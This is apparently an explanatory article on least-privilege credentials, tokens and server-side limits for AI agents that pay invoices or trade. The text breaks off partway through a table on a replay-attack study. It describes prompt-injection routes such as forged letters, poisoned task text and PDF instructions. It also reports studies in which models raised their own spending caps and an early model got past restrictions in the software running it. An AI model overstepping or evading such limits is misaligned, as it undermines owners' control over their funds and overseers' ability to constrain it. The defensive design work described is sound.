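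An agent may also not need to hold the credential itself. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) points out that tools can contain their own credentials, tool servers can retain old tokens, and confused deputies can act on an agent's behalf. The accounting package that uploads a payments file every evening is one such deputy.

Noyan concedes part of this when he says that attackers could bypass his layers by exploiting flaws in the surrounding software. But his evaluation can't test the claim, because he compares lists of permissions and never lets an agent look for another route. A defensible version would be that withholding a credential prevents its misuse if the agent can't obtain it, or an equivalent, through anything it does hold. Checking that means tracing authority in Miller's sense, which is manageable for the invoice agent because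 it has only three permissions.

### Showing the agent how much privilege each tool needs

Even a well-chosen set can include two tools that do the same job with very different power. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose *elastic least privilege*, in which the agent's planner, the part that chooses its actions, can see what each option would cost in privilege. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions. It can borrow others for a limited time, within an outer boundary set by its owner, and pays for them from an allowance that refills. (This allowance measures privilege and has nothing to do with the mandate's budget of money.)

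Each minute, the system deducts *s* × Σ*hw* from the agent's allowance, summed over the permissions the agent has borrowed. The weight *w* could be 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. The multiplier *s* depends on how many of three properties the session has: exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and the ability to communicate externally or change things. It is 1.5 for one property and 3 for two. The system refuses any request that would add the third, even if the agent has plenty of allowance left.

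In the paper's example, an agent repairs a failing software build in a public project. Reading the code costs 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute, while reading and writing it costs (1 + 3) × 3 = 12. Over twenty minutes, an agent that starts with read access and borrows write access for only six minutes spends 93 units. Holding both permissions for all twenty minutes would cost 240. The parameters are illustrative and the paper reports only a short simulation, so the example isn't evidence that real agents would economise.

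The invoice agent already reads financial records and makes payments, so the ban on combining all three properties supports keeping PDFs away from it. Metering authority by the minute is less useful for payments. The paper acknowledges that its bound limits how much authority an agent holds and for how long, while harm can occur in seconds. For irreversible actions, it proposes an outright ban or approval for each one.

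Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested the underlying hypothesis in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They ran eight language models on 544 scenarios from a public benchmark, ToolPrivBench. Each scenario offers three ordinary tools and three needlessly powerful ones, and any of the six can finish the task. The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, but a second call works.

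The researchers labelled each tool with its class (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. They tested these labels alone, an instruction to follow least privilege alone, both together, neither, and irrelevant labels that gave a response time. Nothing forced the models to comply. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, the largest model from the Qwen family.

| What the model received | Used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without one |
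|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |
| Response-time labels | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |

The labels halve the rate in the first column, but their effect in the second is less impressive. With labels alone, the model usually tried the three ordinary tools, got three errors and then used a powerful one. The instruction recommends retrying at the same level of privilege, which the scenarios required. Labels and instruction together raised the share of tasks finished without a powerful tool on seven of the eight models, but even in the best row above, the model used a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios.

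Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, used a powerful tool in only 7.9% of scenarios with neither aid, but it finished just 19.9% of them because it typically tried each ordinary tool once and then reported the failure. The tools and errors were simulated, and the labels came from a language model whose choice of class matched an independent rater's 82% of the time. An attacker who can edit a tool's description can also edit its label, and Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels complement enforcement but can't replace it.

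### Narrowing tools, calls, arguments and data

A system can narrow permissions at several levels, and the coarsest is the tool. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) identifies two failures: agents keep permissions they don't need, and they fail to use tools they do need. AgenTRIM restricts which tools the agent can use at each step. The invoice agent would have no email tool, and it could lose its payment tool after the third payment while it still checks the payments' status. But removing tools doesn't limit how the agent uses the remaining ones. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of several agent frameworks, found that they control which tools an agent has but don't, by default, authorise each call.

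*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) works with the permissions that online services already offer. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. Each OAuth permission, or *scope*, covers certain operations, and a broad scope can contain narrower ones. MiniScope reconstructs these relationships, then solves an optimisation problem to find the set of scopes with the lowest total weight that covers every call the task needs. Zhu and colleagues designed it partly as an alternative to handwritten policies, which require expertise, and to having a language model enforce the limits, which gives no firm guarantee.

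A task may not have a single smallest set of permissions. Suppose the accounting package offers one scope for all of this week's invoices and another for everything about a chosen supplier. Either would let the agent read the three invoices, but the first also reveals what other suppliers charged this week, and the second reveals old contracts with these three. Neither set contains the other, so which one counts as smaller depends on the weights someone assigned to the permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) observes that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether its optimum is unique. A firm using this method should at least know who set the weights.

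An OAuth scope usually allows a type of operation, such as a transfer, without fixing the amount or the recipient. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents PAuth, which checks the amount and recipient against the task. The user signs the task text, and each service involved receives it. A language model at the service translates the text into simple code, and ordinary software extracts from that code the exact call the service should expect. Services also sign the values they return, so the agent can't invent them.

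Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance exceeds $1,000. Citi returns a signed balance of $1,200. Chase verifies the signature, checks that the balance exceeds $1,000, and divides it by four. It then accepts a payment of $300 to Citi. If the agent tries to pay $301, or to pay anyone else, Chase refers the payment back to the user.

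Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, 16 of them in banking, and on 634 calls that departed from the tasks by changing an amount or recipient, using an unrelated tool or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 by having the service ask the user, so a careless user could still approve a bad call. It let all 100 tasks through without asking the user when the descriptions were complete, but only 71 with the original wording. Sharma and colleagues admit that the benchmark suits their method, because most descriptions are clear and every necessary tool is available. Translation was cheap, at $0.002 to $0.038 per task on average, but every participating bank would have to run a language model and read its customers' instructions.

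The last level is the data a tool returns. The invoice agent only needs to know whether a payment is pending, complete or refused, but a full statement would include much more. In Noyan's tests, permission to read the database accounted for 34% of the weighted excess that remained, and he suggests splitting that permission by how sensitive the data is. *ToolMinimize* (2026) applies the same idea to personal data that agents put into their calls, though its 90 scenarios used simulated profiles of four language models, not the models themselves.

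### Ambiguous or manipulated tasks

The main objection to deriving permissions from a task description is that a vague description, or one an attacker has influenced, produces permissions that are too broad.

Sharma and colleagues reply that ambiguity is a separate problem. OAuth grants a program the general power to make transfers even when the user has asked for exactly $100 to go to Bob, so a clearer request wouldn't narrow the permission. This is a valid criticism of OAuth, but PAuth needs clear requests to work. One of the 29 tasks that failed with their original wording asked the agent to check and update next month's rent. The researchers' version adds that the rent should be 1,200, which somebody has to find out. If the figure comes from a forged letter, the request will be clear but the amount will be wrong. Under PAuth the agent can fill in such a value, highlight it and ask the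 user to sign the new text, so the protection depends on how carefully the user reads it.

When PAuth can't determine a value or receives a call that doesn't match, it prompts the user. Sharma and colleagues argue that translation errors will therefore nearly always cause unnecessary prompts, because wrong code could match an attacker's payment only by producing the exact account number and amount by chance. This argument is convincing for random errors, but it doesn't cover an attacker who gets his account number into the task text before the user signs it.

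*Authority Is Not a String* derives permissions before the agent reads anything from outside, which blocks attacks that arrive later, such as instructions in a PDF. This doesn't help if the bookkeeper forwards a supplier's email with the words "please deal with this", because the email is then part of the task. Fixed ceilings limit the damage in that case, but perhaps not by much. In Noyan's company, a poisoned description could still give a Finance agent up to 19 of the 31 units.

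The firm can avoid most of this for its invoices. If the bookkeeper selects "pay approved invoices" from a menu and the software takes the invoice numbers from the accounting records, no free text influences the permissions. Tasks that people can only describe in their own words remain exposed, and for those the limits on money matter more than the derived permissions, because a €4,200 budget still limits spending when the agent has five tools it shouldn't have.

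### When a permission is missing

Wrongful refusals, which Noyan treats as an inconvenience that gives an attacker nothing, can be worse with payments. Suppose the firm forgets to let the agent read payment statuses. If the agent submits the €900 payment and the connection fails, it can't find out whether the bank accepted the instruction. Trying again may send the supplier €1,800 in total, unless the verifier enforces the limit of one payment per invoice, and giving up may leave the supplier unpaid.

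In ToolPrivBench, retrying after a temporary error is always correct, because the second call to an ordinary tool succeeds. A payment agent should retry only if the error guarantees that no payment took place, or if the bank recognises the second request as a repeat of the first. Otherwise, it is better to stop and report the problem, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 tends to do.

A refusal for lack of permission is different because trying again won't change the result. The verifier should return the name of the missing permission, and the agent should pass that on without trying to get around the refusal. It can still pay the other two invoices if they don't depend on the missing permission. Its report to the bookkeeper should list what it has paid, what it hasn't and what it can't determine. The bookkeeper can then pay by hand or approve wider access. Because this takes time, the firm should try out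 the permissions with a test payment well before 17:00 on Friday.

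## Choosing the credential and how long it lasts

Once the firm knows which permissions its agent needs, it has to find a credential that grants them and little else. No credential in common use can express all eight of the mandate's limits, so another system has to enforce any that the chosen credential leaves out.

In the table below, the row on one-seller tokens is based on Stripe's reference page *The Shared Payment Issued Token object*, and the row on card networks is based on Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025). Terms vary for the other credentials, so their rows describe the usual case.

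| Credential | Limits it can express | Who enforces them | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only data access | Which accounts, and which data about them | The bank or data provider | It expires, or the customer withdraws consent |
| Virtual card, single-use or locked to one merchant | Merchant, amount, expiry date | The card issuer | After one payment, on expiry, or when the holder cancels it |
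| Processor token for one seller (Stripe) | Seller, currency, total amount, expiry | Stripe | The seller uses it up or closes it, it expires, or its issuer revokes it |
| Card-network token for agents (Visa, Mastercard) | Merchant, amount and currency of each purchase | The network and the card issuer | Through the network's token-management service |
| OAuth token with payment details | Action, payee's account, exact amount, expiry | The bank | It expires, or the bank revokes it |
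| Exchange key without withdrawal rights | Reading and trading only | The exchange | Usually only when the owner deletes it |
| Wallet session key | Recipients, amounts and times, if the wallet supports them | The wallet's program on the blockchain | At a coded expiry, or when the owner removes it |
| Prefunded sub-account | Total amount | The bank or exchange that holds it | The money runs out, or the owner moves it |

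The prefunded sub-account is the crudest of these and often the most useful, because it reduces *B*, the money the agent can draw on. Suppose the firm moves €4,200 into a separate account with its own password, no overdraft and no automatic top-up. Even an agent that holds the password can lose at most €4,200. The agent could still send all of it to a stranger, because a limited balance doesn't restrict payees.

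A virtual card is a card number that an issuer creates for a limited purpose. Locking it to a merchant restricts who gets paid, but the agent can still buy the wrong item from that merchant. The firm's suppliers want bank transfers, so a virtual card wouldn't help with the three invoices.

Stripe's token mainly limits the seller. The business that runs the agent keeps the buyer's card in its own Stripe account and creates a token that one seller can charge. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* has the agent set the maximum to the purchase total, and the seller never receives the card number. Stripe's sample token allows $10 and lasts 24 hours. But the business's software can still create another token for a different seller. Ordinary software should therefore create these tokens from the mandate, without letting the language model choose the seller or the maximum.

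Card-network tokens cover more sellers. American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce* reports that Stripe can obtain a Visa or Mastercard token scoped to the customer's intent, which the agent can use with any seller that accepts agentic payments. Visa narrows the permission at the time of purchase by requiring the software to submit the amount, the currency, the merchant's name and web address, and evidence that the cardholder has used a passkey (a sign-in key stored on the user's device) before it can get payment credentials. PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers* reports that users can also preset dollar limits and merchant categories. In December 2025 the guide still described the passkey service as a pilot that might contain bugs. Visa also requires agent providers to register before they can use the system in production, so a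 small firm would probably have to go through a registered provider.

An exchange key without withdrawal rights still allows ruinous trades, so the owner should pair it with a sub-account that holds only the money for the task. A session key is a second key that a cryptocurrency wallet accepts for a limited set of transactions. It works only if a program on the blockchain controls the wallet and checks each transaction, because an ordinary wallet accepts any transaction signed with its key. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that irreversible tasks such as trades need stricter controls than reversible ones such as drafting an email. By the same reasoning, a wallet key should have tighter limits than a card, because a cardholder can dispute a charge.

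An OAuth token with payment details fits the three invoices best, if the firm's bank offers one. Otherwise the firm can use the sub-account and have its own software check the payees.

### A token for one payee and one amount

An ordinary OAuth scope doesn't restrict a payment to a specific amount or payee. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), an internet standard by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, lets a token carry the details of a particular transfer. For the second invoice, those details might look like this:

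| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Type | Payment initiation |
| Actions | Initiate, check status |
| Amount | EUR 900.00 |
| Creditor's account | NL91 ABNA 0417 1643 00 |
| Reference | B-352 |

The process has five steps:

1. The firm's software sends these details to the bank's authorisation server, the system that issues tokens.
2. The server refuses the request if it contains a type or field the server doesn't recognise.
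3. The server shows the details to the bookkeeper, who approves them and may choose the account to pay from.
4. The server issues a token and makes the approved details available to the bank's payment service, either inside the token or on request.
5. The payment service compares the agent's payment with those details before accepting it.

The standard's example uses euros ("123.50"), but the firm's mandate uses cents. The software has to convert 90000 to 900.00, and someone should test that conversion.

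Each invoice needs its own entry in the request, because an entry that lists several values in the standard's common fields grants every combination of them. In one of the standard's examples, a request for read and write access to contacts and photos grants both kinds of access to both kinds of data. A bank that applied this rule to lists of payees and amounts would allow the €3,300 overpayment that the mandate was written to prevent.

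The standard has no common field for a budget or a number of payments. A sample token for a €123.50 transfer lasts an hour, and whether the agent can use it twice in that hour depends on how the bank has defined that type of payment, so the firm should ask the bank. If the bank doesn't make the token single-use, the firm's software has to count the payments.

The request normally passes through the user's browser, where someone could alter it. An agent that operates the browser could do this easily, so the firm's software should sign the request or send it directly to the bank's server.

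### Tying a token to the agent's key

Most tokens are *bearer tokens*, which work for anyone who has a copy. Copies leak through log files, software bugs and services that receive a token and reuse it elsewhere. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* describes a way to make a stolen copy useless on its own (Fett, Campbell et al., RFC 9449).

1. The agent's software creates a private key and a matching public key. When it requests a token, it sends the public key and a signature made with the private one.
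2. The authorisation server ties the token to that public key.
3. For every later request, the software signs a short proof. It contains the type of web request, the address it is going to, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
4. The payment service checks the signature against the key tied to the token, and checks that the proof matches the request.

A thief who finds the token in a log can't sign a proof. If he also finds an old proof, the payment service can reject it because of its age or because its identifier has already been used.

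The proof doesn't cover the body of the request, which is where a payment's amount and payee usually are. RFC 9396 addresses this by specifying both values in the token itself. An agent that pays invoices should have a token with both protections.

Key binding doesn't help if the attacker can make the agent's own software sign. Malicious code running inside a web application can use the private key without stealing it, a case that Fett and colleagues treat as out of scope. Such code could also sign proofs dated in the future and send them to the attacker along with the token. The server can prevent this by requiring a fresh, unpredictable value in each proof. Prompt injection poses the same basic problem, since the software will correctly sign a payment that the model requests because of an attacker's instructions.

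An agent that can read files may also be able to read its own private key, so the key belongs on a different machine or in storage that prevents export.

### The credential broker

A language model works from the text in its *context*, which includes the user's request, the documents it has read and the results of its tool calls. If a password is in the context, an attacker may be able to get the model to repeat it in an email or a web request, and it may also end up in transcripts that many people can read. A *credential broker* avoids this by holding the secret itself and acting on the agent's request. For the €900 invoice, it could work as follows.

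1. The agent asks the broker to pay invoice B-352. It doesn't send an amount, an account number or a secret.
2. The broker checks which agent is asking and looks up the invoice in the mandate.
3. The broker obtains a token from the bank, signs the proof and submits the payment.
4. The broker tells the agent whether the bank accepted the payment, refused it or hasn't confirmed either way. It removes any secrets from the bank's reply.

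AP2's Credential Provider does part of this job, and the protocol keeps card data away from shopping agents. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* describes a gateway that authenticates to outside services on an agent's behalf.

Hiding the secret doesn't limit what the agent can do with it. If the broker offers a tool that sends any amount to any account, the agent can send the full €60,000 without seeing the password. The broker can also become a confused deputy. Each AWS gateway runs under a single role, which must cover everything the services behind it require. If the firm's invoice agent and payroll agent share a gateway, the gateway has permission to do both jobs and must keep their requests apart. AWS recommends passing the user's identity through the gateway so that the services behind it can apply that user's own limits.

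The agent still needs a credential to identify itself to the broker. That credential is less dangerous than a bank password because it works only at the broker, where a thief could get no more than the mandate allows. But the broker is another system the firm has to keep online, and attackers will want to break into it.

### Passing one invoice to a sub-agent

The mandate for the three invoices forbids delegation. If the firm changed that line to let the main agent hand invoice B-352 to a sub-agent, the sub-agent would need a *derived credential*, which is one obtained by using another credential. A derived credential should never be broader than the original.

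*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) compares three ways for a service to pass on limited access. The service can relay every request itself, as a broker does, but this adds delay and requires everyone to trust it. It can ask the issuer for a new, narrower credential. Or it can use a *macaroon*, a credential that its holder can narrow without contacting anyone.

A macaroon is a list of conditions, called caveats, followed by a short code. The code comes from a function called HMAC, which combines a message with a secret key so that nobody without the key can produce the result. The bank has a secret key *K* and issues the main agent's macaroon by computing

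*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, mandate number)

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "before 13:30 UTC on 9 October").

The main agent receives the mandate number, the condition and *s*₁. To narrow the credential, it uses *s*₁ as the key for the next step:

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "invoice is B-352")

*s*₃ = HMAC(*s*₂, "before 13:15 UTC on 9 October").

The agent gives the sub-agent the mandate number, all three conditions and *s*₃, but keeps *s*₁ and *s*₂ to itself. When the sub-agent requests the payment, the bank recomputes the chain from *K*, checks that it ends in *s*₃, and then checks that every condition holds. To delete the last condition, the sub-agent would need *s*₂, which it can't work out from *s*₃. It can add conditions, but they can only narrow the credential. If it adds "invoice is C-2041", for example, no payment will satisfy both invoice conditions.

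A condition can also require fresh proof from another service, such as one that records the bookkeeper's approvals. A basic macaroon is a bearer credential, but Madden (2024), in a presentation, lists key binding among the OAuth fields that can serve as conditions. He also gives two reasons not to use macaroons: there is no formal standard, and few people like the main software library. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge another disadvantage, that only the service with the secret key can verify the HMAC version.

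*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693) standardises how to ask the issuer for a narrower token. The main agent sends the bank's authorisation server its own token and another that identifies the sub-agent, and asks for one that covers only B-352. The server can issue a delegation token, which names both the firm and the sub-agent acting for it, or an impersonation token, which makes the sub-agent indistinguishable from the firm. Delegation is better for payments because the bank's records will show which agent was responsible if €900 goes missing.

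Unlike a macaroon, an exchanged token is narrower only if the server makes it so. The server has to compare the new request with the old permission, and Lodderstedt and colleagues point out that no standard method exists. Services may differ, for example, on whether permission to write includes permission to read. For the invoice, the server can require the same payee and amount, and an expiry no later than the original's.

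The server should also make the main agent authenticate itself before exchanging a token. Otherwise, anyone who steals the token can exchange it for others. The new token doesn't depend on the old one, so revoking the main agent's token may leave the sub-agent's working. The server can also issue a *refresh token*, a longer-lasting credential for obtaining new tokens, which might let the sub-agent keep working after the main agent's access ends. Jones and colleagues say servers typically won't issue a refresh token when exchanging one temporary credential for another, and the firm should make sure its bank doesn't.

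Longer chains of agents are harder to check. Two drafts, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) and *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), argue that existing standards lack consistent rules for recording who delegated to whom. Until a standard is agreed, it seems sensible to allow only one level of delegation.

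Neither method divides the budget, so the main agent and the sub-agent could both pay B-352. To prevent this, the bank has to count payments by mandate number, which every derived credential shares, rather than by token.

### Setting the expiry

The mandate runs from Wednesday morning to Friday afternoon, 56 hours in all, but paying three invoices takes minutes. The firm should issue the credential when the work begins and set its expiry to

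min(*s* + *t* + *m*, *D*),

where *s* is the start time, *t* the expected length of the task, *m* a margin for delays and *D* the deadline.

Suppose the agent starts at 13:00 UTC on Friday and the job normally takes 10 minutes. The slowest test run took 25 minutes, so the firm adds a margin of 20 minutes. The credential expires at 13:30, as in the macaroon above, and is valid for less than 1% of the mandate's 56 hours. If the agent starts at 14:50 instead, the credential expires at the 15:00 deadline, because the full 30 minutes would last until 15:20.

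The margin should come from test runs where possible. AWS suggests sessions of 15 to 60 minutes for agents' temporary credentials, which is a reasonable starting range for a task with no history. A firm might accept a smaller margin, and more failures, for transfers it can't reverse.

A credential expires by the verifier's clock, so the agent should allow for a difference between that clock and its own. It also shouldn't start a payment in the last minute or so, because the credential might expire before it can check the result. It's better to let the permission to check a payment's status outlast the permission to make one. RFC 9396 lists these as separate actions, and an agent can request a new token with fewer permissions than the bookkeeper approved. The firm could end the permission to pay at 13:30 and let the agent check the three payments until Monday.

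### One long token or many short ones

Some tasks need access throughout the day, such as paying invoices as the bookkeeper approves them. The firm could issue either one 24-hour token or 15-minute tokens that the agent's software renews while the mandate is live.

| | One 24-hour token | 15-minute tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals in a day | 0 | 95 |
| Longest a stolen token can work | 24 hours | 15 minutes |
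| Average time left if stolen at random | 12 hours | 7.5 minutes |
| Chance that a renewal fails that day, at 0.1% each | 0% | 9% |

The 9% chance is 1 − 0.999⁹⁵, assuming independent failures. With a failure rate of 1% instead of 0.1%, the chance rises to 62%. If each interruption costs €20 of the bookkeeper's time, a 9% daily chance costs about €1.80 a day on average. Renewal would be worth that if it prevented a €60,000 theft more than once every 33,000 days, or a €4,200 theft more than once every 2,300 days.

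Short-lived tokens protect against an attacker who gets the token late, such as someone who finds yesterday's token in a log. They do little against an attacker who already controls the agent, since a payment takes seconds. They also add little when the token's permissions are already narrow. If a token can pay only three approved invoices, once each, a thief who has it for 24 hours can do little beyond making those payments.

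Protecting the refresh token matters more than shortening the life of the tokens it renews, because a thief who can use it can keep obtaining new ones until the mandate ends or somebody revokes access. The broker should hold the refresh token, and the issuer can also bind it to a key using RFC 9449. Before each renewal, the issuer should check that the mandate is still live and the task isn't finished, which also limits how long a token can outlast a decision to withdraw access.

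A failed renewal does the most harm when the agent has submitted a payment but hasn't yet learned the result, because the agent may then pay twice. Renewing after 10 minutes leaves five minutes to retry, which is enough for a brief outage. If the issuer is down for longer, the agent should start no new payments and tell the bookkeeper which earlier payments are unconfirmed.

The agent often doesn't need to hold a payment credential all day. An agent waiting for the price of some shoes to fall only needs to read prices, and the broker can request a payment token when the price reaches the limit.

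### Subscriptions and other long tasks

The firm's electricity mandate lasts a year and allows twelve payments of €80 to €160. A year-long payment token would give standing access that went unused nearly all of that time. The broker can instead obtain a 30-minute token each month when the bill arrives, so payment tokens exist for about six hours a year. The broker still needs a lasting credential or consent from the bank to get these tokens, so standing access remains, but out of the model's reach. The bank should apply the mandate's limits to the broker too.

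With many subscriptions, the seller charges the customer and the agent isn't involved after the first month, so the credential has to work whenever the seller uses it. A virtual card locked to the seller, with a monthly limit, suits this well if the issuer offers one.

Stripe's token is a worse fit. Its usage limits are a currency, a total amount and an expiry date. They don't cap each charge or set an interval between charges. For a subscription at $20 a month, a token worth $240 that lasts a year would apparently let the seller take the full $240 in the first month. A new $20 token each month would prevent that, but somebody has to supply each one on time. Lago's billing software treats a charge to an expired or exhausted token as a failed payment and starts chasing the customer for the money. The seller can't collect until someone attaches a new token.

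Lago also uses the token only if the customer has no other payment method in Stripe. If the firm's ordinary card is still on file, Lago charges that card and the token's limits don't apply. The firm should remove the card before relying on the token, and check after the first charge which payment method the seller charged.

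## Enforcing the limits outside the model

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, lets customers connect AI agents that trade for them and buy market data. Its guide suggests a prompt that asks the agent to research a currency and spend at most 1 USDC in total (USDC is a cryptocurrency meant to be worth one dollar). The guide warns that Coinbase's servers don't enforce such an instruction. They do cap each data payment at 5 USDC. An agent that overlooked its instruction could make ten payments of 5 USDC, each within the cap.

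The 1 USDC total is an *instruction*. The model weighs it against everything else it reads, including the user's goal, web pages and messages from strangers, and then chooses an action. The 5 USDC maximum is an *enforced limit*, which a verifier applies to every payment whatever the model has decided. Only enforced limits belong in the formula for the most an agent can lose. If the firm with three invoices writes "never spend more than €4,200" in the agent's prompt and nowhere else, the bound is still the €60,000 in its account. (A message telling the agent to stop is also an instruction.)

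AP2 writes this distinction into its specification by requiring mandate checks to run in deterministic code. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* bases this rule on the assumption that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, so the protocol treats every language model and every agent as a potential attacker. A language model asked whether $107 is more than $100 would nearly always answer correctly, but an attacker could mislead that model too by adding text to the order. A numerical comparison in ordinary code gives the same answer whatever else the order contains.

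AP2's *Agent Authorization* adds that even well-behaved agents need tighter constraints than human users, because agents' processes are non-deterministic. Coinbase's tests show some of this variation. Claude previewed an order in the chat and asked for confirmation, while ChatGPT placed it in one turn. Less capable models sometimes ordered the wrong product, such as ether priced in dollars instead of in USDC. A customer who relies on the agent to ask first therefore gets that protection from one product but not another, while a limit on Coinbase's servers applies to both.

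### Evidence that models overstep limits

*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026), a study from Cornell Tech and Yale, found that nine of ten models raised their own spending cap in at least one run, with no attacker involved. It also cites Anthropic's experience with early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, which repeatedly got past restrictions in the software that ran them. The earlier test of tool choice by Parkinson and colleagues also suggests that models can't be relied on to limit themselves, because telling one model to follow least privilege reduced its use of needlessly powerful tools but didn't end it.

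"At least one run" is a reasonable threshold for an agent that does the same job every week. If an agent oversteps a limit on 5% of runs, the chance that it does so at least once in 52 weekly runs is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. None of this evidence gives the rate for an ordinary firm's agent, but it suggests that the firm shouldn't assume the rate is zero.

### Keeping the limits out of the agent's reach

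The agent must not be able to change its own limits or approve changes to them. A verifier that correctly enforces a €4,200 budget gives no protection if the agent can edit the file that contains the figure. Requiring a person to approve every edit doesn't help if the agent can supply the approval itself.

Checking this means tracing the agent's authority as well as its permissions. For each limit, the firm should find out where the verifier stores it, which programs can change it, what the verifier accepts as proof that a person approved a change, and whether the agent could produce that proof. The last is the easiest to get wrong. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no protocol can guarantee that an approval came from a person if all that person's messages to the service pass through a machine the agent controls. The bookkeeper should therefore approve changes on a separate device that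 the agent can't read or operate.

Dakota, which offers payment services to other companies' software, builds part of the rule into its mandates. Only a recognised signer other than the one a mandate binds can amend that mandate. The signature covers the new rule and the mandate's new version number, so nobody can reuse a signature for version 2 to create version 3. Replacing one payee with another counts as adding a payee, because the new one starts with an unspent budget.

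Lowering a limit can stop all payments. If the agent has already spent €3,000 this month and the bookkeeper lowers the monthly limit to €2,500, the agent can't pay anyone until the month ends. Dakota recommends explaining this to users, who may not realise it.

### Coinbase's limits on trading agents

Coinbase announced Agent Controls for its trading agents on 11 November 2026. A customer can set one dollar limit for each order and another for the total value of all orders in the previous 24 hours. Coinbase checks every new or edited order on its servers and refuses any that would exceed a limit, with an error showing how much of the limit is left. The agent can read the limits but can't change them.

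Another control stops trading after a loss the customer has specified. The trade publication The Paypers reports that customers change these settings through their own account, which they log in to with a password and a second authentication step. This follows the design rule as long as the agent can't use that login. A customer who lets an agent operate a browser should not be signed in to Coinbase in that browser.

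Suppose a customer allows $100 per order and $1,000 in any 24-hour period. The agent can place ten orders of $100 and then has to wait. If the limit applied to calendar days, the agent could trade $1,000 at 23:59 and another $1,000 at 00:01. A rolling limit prevents this because at 00:01 the verifier still counts the orders from two minutes earlier.

The volume limit restricts how much the agent trades, which is only loosely related to how much it loses. An agent limited to $1,000 of orders a day can place $30,000 of orders over 30 days, and could lose a large part of the portfolio through a series of bad trades within that limit. Coinbase therefore advises customers to create a separate portfolio, put in only what they are willing to risk, and restrict the agent to it.

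The limits don't apply to closing a position, to exit orders attached to a trade, to conversions, or to transfers between the customer's own portfolios, and the agent can always cancel an order. Exempting orders that reduce risk makes sense, because a limit that stopped the agent from closing a losing position could make the loss worse. But because transfers are also exempt, an agent with access to two portfolios could apparently move money between them without using up its limit, so isolation works best if the agent can use only one.

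Coinbase estimates an order's value when the agent submits it, excluding fees. A market order, which executes at the best available price, can therefore cost more than its estimate. For purchases, the agent can avoid this by specifying the dollars to spend instead of the quantity to buy. If a limit applies and Coinbase can't value an order, it refuses the order, in line with fail-safe defaults. But until the customer sets a limit, Coinbase doesn't cap the agent's orders.

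### Using each authorisation once

The verifier can check a $100 cap by looking at one order. It also needs a record of earlier orders to check a 24-hour limit, a budget or a maximum number of payments. Under AP2, a verifier can assess repeat payments only by tracking the mandates the agent has already presented.

The agent's own account of what it has paid is no substitute for enforcing limits outside the model. AP2 requires that the agent's language model be unable to alter the receipts showing which attempts failed. But if an agent signs several purchases under one open mandate anyway, AP2 permits but does not require wallets, networks and payment processors to reject them (they "MAY" do so), so the principal has to ask whether they do.

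An agent can pay twice even without an attacker or a faulty mandate. If it retries the €900 payment after a lost connection, a bank that keeps no record of the first request will pay again, because each request is within the limits on payee, amount and time. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, that checking only the first call can't solve this, because a retry may repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown.

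A *single-use identifier* prevents a repeated request from causing a second payment. Before the first attempt, the firm's software creates an identifier for the payment, perhaps from the mandate and invoice numbers, and sends it with every attempt. The bank records the identifier when it accepts the payment. If the identifier arrives again with the same amount and payee, the bank returns the earlier result without paying again. If the amount or payee is different, the bank refuses the request.

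Programmers usually call this identifier an *idempotency key*. Coinbase tells agents to create one before each data payment and to reuse it if the request times out, because a new key can put another hold on the customer's money. This is good advice, but it relies on the agent to follow it. A model that creates a new key for each attempt removes the protection, and two sub-agents that both try to pay B-352 would create different keys. It is safer for the broker to derive the key from the mandate.

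### The AP2 replay study

Single-use identifiers can also stop a *replay attack*, in which an attacker copies a valid mandate from a log and submits it again. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier designed at eBay to stop these attacks and tested in a simulation. The verifier sits between the agents and the merchants and checks each request as follows.

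1. It checks the mandate's signature and refuses the mandate if it is older than a set window, such as 60 seconds.
2. It computes a hash from details of the actual request, such as the task, the agent, the merchant and the permitted action, and compares it with a hash inside the signed mandate.
3. It looks up the mandate's *nonce*, a value that may appear only once, and records it if it is new. The lookup and the recording are one indivisible operation, so two copies that arrive together can't both pass.
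4. It forwards the request to the merchant if every check has succeeded.

The researchers also ran the verifier without the second check, without the third, and without either.

| Checks in use | Stops a repeat of the same purchase | Stops a mandate redirected to another merchant or task |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and age only | No | No |
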